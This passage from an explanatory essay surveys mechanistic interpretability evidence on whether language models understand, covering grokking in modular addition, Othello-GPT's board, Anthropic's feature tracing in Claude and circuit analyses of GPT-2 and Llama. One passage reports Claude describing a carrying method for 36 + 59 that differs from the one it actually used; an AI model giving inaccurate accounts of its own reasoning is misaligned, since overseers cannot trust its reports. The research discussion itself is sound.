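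Changing the format of a test needs care, because the new format can be easier to answer from memory. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of discs between pegs one at a time, and ten discs take 1,023 moves. Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that reasoning models failed completely once there were enough discs, even when the prompt included the method. Alex Lawsen objected that writing out every move used up the space allowed for an answer, and that models did well when asked for a program that would print the moves. Asking for a program avoided the length limit, but such programs are common in programming textbooks, so a model could supply one from memory.

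GPT-4o might have recalled the correct definition of ABAB, since definitions of it are common on the web. It is less likely to have recalled "soft", because a memorised poem would presumably have had the right ending. We could test for recall by describing an invented scheme, say one in which the first line rhymes with the fourth and the second with the fifth, and seeing whether GPT-4o could explain and follow it.

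Suppose the model could list rhymes for "out" and had as much room as it needed to work, but still filled new gaps with words that rhymed with the wrong line. Suppose it also marked the wrong lines when we asked which ones have to rhyme. We would then have a rule that explained its errors and predicted new ones, as Erlwanger had for Benny, and good reason to say that the model could define the rhyme scheme without understanding it.

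## Evidence from inside trained networks

If GPT-4o keeps filling the gap in an ABAB poem with the wrong rhyme, further questions can narrow down the cause, but they can't reveal how it arrives at the word. On Ned Block's view, that process is what matters. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers with access to a network's parameters can record every number it computes on the way to an answer, change some of them and run the network again.

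### Features, circuits and interventions

The layers of a language model compute lists of numbers. As with image classifiers, researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. The further a list lies in the "Golden Gate Bridge" direction, for example, the more strongly the model represents the bridge.

Researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, use it to explain what counts as evidence for a feature. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in different languages and to pictures of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't just a feature for bridges or famous landmarks. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude's responses kept returning to the bridge and described it as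 Claude's own physical form.

Holding the feature at a high value is an intervention, which gives better evidence than observation alone, because part of a network could respond reliably to the bridge without affecting the answer. Researchers can also set some of a network's internal values to zero (ablation) or copy values from one run into another (patching). If they copy the values that represent "August" into a run on a question about April, the model should answer as if asked about August.

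A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable procedure. Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it, or by removing everything else, and seeing what the network can still do.

### Adding on circles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost completely how a small network adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but still failed on the others, so it had apparently memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late improvement "grokking".

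The network learned to represent each number $a$ as the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$ and the whole number $k$ sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie on the circle. Adding two of these angles adds the numbers modulo 113, because numbers that differ by a multiple of 113 have the same position on the circle.

Kripke's sceptic asked about the sum 68 + 57. The ordinary answer is 125, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 113. With $k=14$, each step of 1 moves 14/113 of the way round the circle. Leaving out whole turns, 68 lands at 48/113 of a turn and 57 at 7/113. These add up to 55/113, which is also where 12 lands.

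The network doesn't handle the angles directly. It stores their sines and cosines and combines them using a standard identity. If $a$ lies at the angle $\alpha$ and $b$ at the angle $\beta$, then

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

It uses another identity to give each possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when the angles match exactly. One circle isn't enough, because 20 lands at 54/113 of a turn and scores almost as well as 12. This network therefore used five circles and added up the scores:

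| $k$ | Score for 12 | Score for 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 |
| Total | 5 | 1.395 |

The real network gives some circles more weight than others, but the right answer wins for the same reason.

Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that this is how the network works. Scores of this form accounted for 95% of the variation in its outputs. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the network much worse. Removing everything else reduced its error measure by 70%, so the parts that didn't fit the description weren't helping.

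They also examined the network at earlier stages of training. For about the first 1,400 passes, it memorised answers. Over the next 8,000, it relied more and more on the circles, even for the sums it had memorised, but its results on other sums hardly changed. Those results improved suddenly only later, as training removed the memorised answers. The training procedure penalised large parameters, and the circles could produce the answers with smaller ones. So for thousands of passes the network had a poor test score even though a general method was partly or wholly in place.

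A lookup table could give the same 12,769 answers, so checking the answers can't distinguish the network from a table. The interventions can, and they are evidence of understanding on Freeborn's account, which holds that understanding requires compression. But that understanding is very narrow, since the network can't add three numbers or use any modulus except 113.

### Othello-GPT's board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between two of their own. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to continue records of Othello games. The training data listed only the names of the squares played, in order, without the rules or any description of the board.

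After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, this model, Othello-GPT, proposed an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It could not have memorised the games it was tested on, because the error rate was only 0.02% even when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

Othello-GPT could still have learned a long list of which moves tend to follow which. To find out whether it kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use the network's internal numbers to predict whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified only 1.7% of squares. A probe is itself a network and might work out the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also trained probes on an Othello-GPT with random parameters. Those probes misclassified at least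 25% of squares.

The researchers then adjusted Othello-GPT's internal numbers until the probe classified one white disc as black, which changes the moves that are legal. This let them control the model's predictions, so it was using its internal representation of the board to choose moves.

Their simplest probes, which could only take weighted sums, were wrong about at least 20% of squares. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such probes work well if they predict whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. This description is more convenient for a network that has to predict both players' moves, because it stays the same whoever's turn it is. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of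 LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

These results count against the view that a model trained to predict the next item in a sequence can learn only superficial statistics. They are weaker evidence against Bender and Koller, who argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because a list of Othello moves determines the board position exactly, while a written conversation leaves out most of what the speakers are talking about.

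### A diagnosis and a calendar

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short description of a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, a headache, nausea and pain in the upper right of her abdomen. When asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances, and its second choice was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the researchers hadn't mentioned in the question.

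Claude could have reached that answer because those words often appear together in medical writing. Queloz and Beckmann explain that the Anthropic team tested this by training a second network to reproduce Claude's computation using features, parts that mostly respond to one concept each, and then tracing which features activated which. The symptoms in the question activated features for preeclampsia, and these activated features for its other symptoms. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the gallbladder or bile ducts, a rival diagnosis whose features were also active.

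This is close to what a dependence account such as Woodward's requires, since Claude's suggestion depended on the disease that explains the symptoms. Queloz and Beckmann's doctor would also want this kind of evidence before trusting a diagnosis. But this evidence covers only one question about one patient, and the doctor would need it for her own patient.

A mechanism that works across more tasks would justify trusting a model on more tasks. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports one in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. When asked which month is six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Like the small network, it adds on several circles at once, but its circles repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 numbers.

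Setting the 28 neurons to zero cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons of that type in the layer to zero, more than 99% of the total, cut it only to 86%. Patching the result of 6 + 8 into questions about months made the model answer "February". Patching results from questions about months into ordinary sums made it give the expected number more than 60% of the time, if we count as correct the cases where it oddly answered 114 instead of 14.

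The model sometimes computed the correct sum internally even when its answer was wrong. It has trouble with questions like "what is twenty months after October?", where the sum is 30. When the researchers patched its internal result from such questions into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the right sum 63% of the time. As noted earlier, a defender who blames a model's failure on an obstacle has to name the obstacle and remove it. Here the obstacle was converting the sum to a month, and the patch removed that step.

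The study also shows that finding a representation with a probe is not enough to establish what the model uses it for. Llama represents the months on a circle with twelve positions but doesn't add on that circle. A researcher who found the circle would naturally assume that the model adds on it, because it would be ideal for this task.

### Rough methods that combine

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by a method few schools teach. According to Queloz and Beckmann's summary of Anthropic's work, one pathway estimates that the answer is around 92, while another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that it ends in 5. Claude combines the two results to get 95.

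Neither pathway can add on its own, but together they can give the exact sum. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate within 4 of the right answer is enough to identify it. This example supports Queloz and Beckmann's warning against concluding that a model lacks understanding because one of its mechanisms is crude. Whether the combination counts as a grasp of addition depends on how often the estimate is close enough, which we can't determine from one sum.

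When asked how it had got 95, Claude described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Hills's test requires someone who understands to be able to explain as well as to infer. Claude can do both here, but the method it explained, though correct, isn't the one it used.

### Twenty circuits for one task

The phrase "the circuit" for a task implies that there is only one. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In their main task, the model reads a sentence like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should prefer "Mary" to "John" as the next word. They looked for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off. Then they searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections.

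Two of the circuits the researchers found in GPT-2 got every sentence right. One had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, out of roughly 32,500 in the model, but they shared only 96. Across twenty searches, the circuits used 7,382 different connections, of which only 11 appeared in all twenty. The researchers concluded that many circuits in GPT-2 can do the task, that these share very little, and that none is privileged.

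The results are a good reason not to speak of "the circuit" as if there were only one, but the circuits have more in common than the small overlap suggests. Twenty random sets of that size would almost never share a single connection, and the 11 shared connections can do the task alone with over 90% accuracy. When the researchers switched off the first circuit, the rest of the model did no better than guessing, although it still contained more than 90% of the second. The second circuit apparently depends on the few connections it shares with the first.

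Three of the 11 connections are enough for 86.7% accuracy. With any one of the three removed, GPT-2 as a whole still gets at least 99.8% right, but with any two removed it gets only about 31%. So no single connection is essential, but some matter far more than others. The search may also exaggerate the variety of circuits. It adjusts thousands of switches until the remaining connections perform the task, so it might produce some circuits that GPT-2 doesn't use when all its connections are on.

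### The same output from different internals

Even on a task as simple as modular addition, networks don't all learn the same mechanism. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that these mechanisms all implement one abstract algorithm, but it cites earlier work in which changing the training settings produced qualitatively different mechanisms.

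In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Akarsh Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that take the position of a point and return its colour, so that running a network for every point draws a picture. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some of these networks over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks in the ordinary way to draw the same pictures.

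The pictures looked the same, but changing the networks' parameters had very different effects. In the bred network that drew a skull, changing one parameter could open the mouth, and another could close an eye. In the conventionally trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that didn't correspond to its parts. Only the bred network seemed to represent the skull as something with a mouth and eyes.

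Each of these networks draws a single picture, so we can check its output at every point, yet the networks still differ in a way that seems relevant to understanding. This supports Block's view that the same behaviour can have better or worse causes. But the comparison involved only a few tiny networks, and people had selected the bred ones over many steps, so it doesn't show how often large models resemble the network that draws the skull with the movable mouth.

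In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained to predict planetary orbits had learned Newton's law of gravity, which determines those orbits. They trained the model on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and used a program to find a formula that fitted its answers. The formula was nonsense, and they got a different one when they used a different sample of solar systems.

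The model had evidently not learned Newton's law in a form it could easily apply to forces, but it may still have learned something general about orbits. On Freeborn's scale, which rises from Brahe's interpolation to Kepler's ellipses and then to Newton's law, the model could be anywhere below Newton's law. The test also examines the model's internals only indirectly, through its response to further training.

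In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained a model to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. It nearly always predicted legal turns, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and the model did much worse when the researchers forced the taxi to make detours. They concluded that it was far from recovering the real map.

Queloz and Beckmann report that they and André Freitas later found an accurate map of Manhattan inside the model. They think the errors arise because the model represents the taxi's position too weakly on unfamiliar journeys, so noise can make it act as if the taxi were at the wrong intersection. If they are right, the 2024 study correctly found that the model was unreliable but was wrong about the reason. Their full study is forthcoming, so other researchers haven't had much chance to check it.

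### Levels of understanding and sound circuitry

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three levels of understanding:

- **Conceptual understanding.** The model has a feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does.
- **State-of-the-world understanding.** The model connects its features so as to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan played basketball, and keeps track of changes. Othello-GPT's board fits here.
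- **Principled understanding.** The model has a compact circuit for a rule that covers many facts, as the modular addition network does.

A model can be at different levels for different tasks, and it may keep using memorised phrases and crude associations alongside its better mechanisms. The levels are therefore more useful than a single verdict on language models in general, but they don't settle what to say when a model has a good mechanism and gives a bad answer.

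Queloz and Beckmann addressed that problem in 2026. They call a mechanism sound if its parts correspond, for good reason and closely enough, to the things that matter for the task, and if it would give reliable answers when it controlled the output. On their view, a model understands what it is doing in a given case if that case correctly activates a sound mechanism and the mechanism controls the output. The mechanism may consist of several rough methods that work together, and the model may use different mechanisms in different cases.

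A sound mechanism can fail to control the answer if it stays inactive, if it starts from the wrong information, as with the taxi's position, or if other mechanisms outweigh it. Queloz and Beckmann cite a study of language models that made mistakes in balancing brackets. Strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from almost zero to nearly 100%. An unsound mechanism can also control the answer and still get good results. A version of GPT-2 classified film reviews as positive or negative fairly well, but relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in good or bad reviews. Swapping the names often reversed its answer.

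For image classifiers, this view weakens the argument from confident errors. GoogLeNet's answer of "gibbon" would show that no sound mechanism controlled its response to the altered panda. But GoogLeNet might still have had such a mechanism, and it might have been in control when the network correctly labelled the original photograph. The network could therefore understand one picture and fail to understand a nearly identical one, which sounds odd if we think of understanding as lasting. Queloz and Beckmann allow for this by separating how deep a model's understanding is from how reliably it governs the model's answers.

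On their view, understanding is easier to establish than to rule out. Researchers can show that a model understands a case by finding one sound mechanism that controls its output. To show that it doesn't, they would have to exclude every alternative, including combinations of crude methods that nobody has thought of. Someone who thinks the model understands could always suggest that the sound mechanism is somewhere else. It is sensible to treat that suggestion as a prediction and ask for the intervention that would confirm it, as researchers did in the studies of months and brackets.

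### Whether a model of the world is enough

Othello-GPT's board is a world model, an internal representation that tracks objects, their states and how those states change. In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model doesn't amount to human understanding, so finding one in an AI system isn't enough to establish that the system understands. They don't claim that AI systems can't understand.

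One of their examples comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641, and one domino never falls. Tracking every domino in a world model could show that none of that domino's neighbours fell, and that none of theirs did either, but it would leave out the best explanation, which is that 641 is prime.

Gupta and Pruthi make a similar point about mathematics and physics. Someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order. She can also picture electrons jumping between fixed orbits, as in Niels Bohr's model of the atom, without knowing that Bohr proposed the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies. On Karl Popper's view, which they adopt for this case, she wouldn't understand the theory because she wouldn't know what problem it solves.

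One reply is that a world model could include abstract facts, such as that 641 is prime. Gupta and Pruthi answer that this would make the idea explain less and be harder to test. Their objection is fair if "world model" comes to mean anything a network might represent, but researchers can test for a particular abstract feature. For example, the Anthropic team could suppress the model's representation of preeclampsia, which explains the symptoms in the patient's description but isn't one of them, and see the answer change.

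How much the objection matters depends on the task. Othello-GPT had to predict legal moves, and understanding that task seems to consist only of tracking the board and applying the rules. Gupta and Pruthi's examples are about understanding *why* something is so, and a representation of the board inside a network is poor evidence of that.

### What the methods can miss

A network can seem to lack a general rule because researchers are describing it in the wrong terms. For multiplication modulo a prime, earlier analyses found that networks seemed to use every possible frequency, which suggested a method with little structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found a simple method by using a form of analysis suited to multiplication. The network turns multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^{2+3} = 3^5$,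 which leaves a remainder of 5.

The opposite mistake is to describe a circuit too neatly. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 for a circuit using a mixture of two tasks, the one with John and Mary and a sequence-completion task. The resulting circuit scored 0.63 on both, where 1 means matching the full model. The circuit for sequence completion scored −0.47 on the task with the names, so the two tasks evidently need different connections. Someone who saw only the mixed circuit and its score could not tell that it combined two unrelated procedures.

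Whether two tasks appear to use the same mechanism can also depend on whether the comparison is between large components or individual neurons. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits for six tasks in several language models. At the level of large components, circuits for different tasks overlapped substantially, and in one case two were identical. At the level of individual neurons, the overlap was never more than 12%.

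A circuit that researchers find using one kind of sentence may not fully explain how the model handles another. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested GPT-2 on sentences that repeated the name it was supposed to choose. The model reused every component of its known circuit, but the researchers had to add 10 or 20 connections to describe what it did. This is mildly encouraging, since the model adapted an existing mechanism to new sentences, but it also means the original description was incomplete.

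Anthropic's diagrams of Claude's reasoning are also incomplete. The second network only approximates Claude's computation, and the team collects the remainder into "error" terms. They then prune the diagrams from millions of connections to a few that people can read. The suppression test independently supports the role of preeclampsia, but the part that nobody can interpret could still contain something important.

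The most complete explanations come from the smallest models. Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain a single-layer network that performs one task. Feucht and colleagues explained how Llama adds but not how it turns 14 into February, and they don't assume that other models work the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B both date from 2024, and the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Queloz and Beckmann point out that some companies now publish evidence about internal mechanisms when they release a model. Outsiders usually can't repeat those tests because they don't have the models' parameters.
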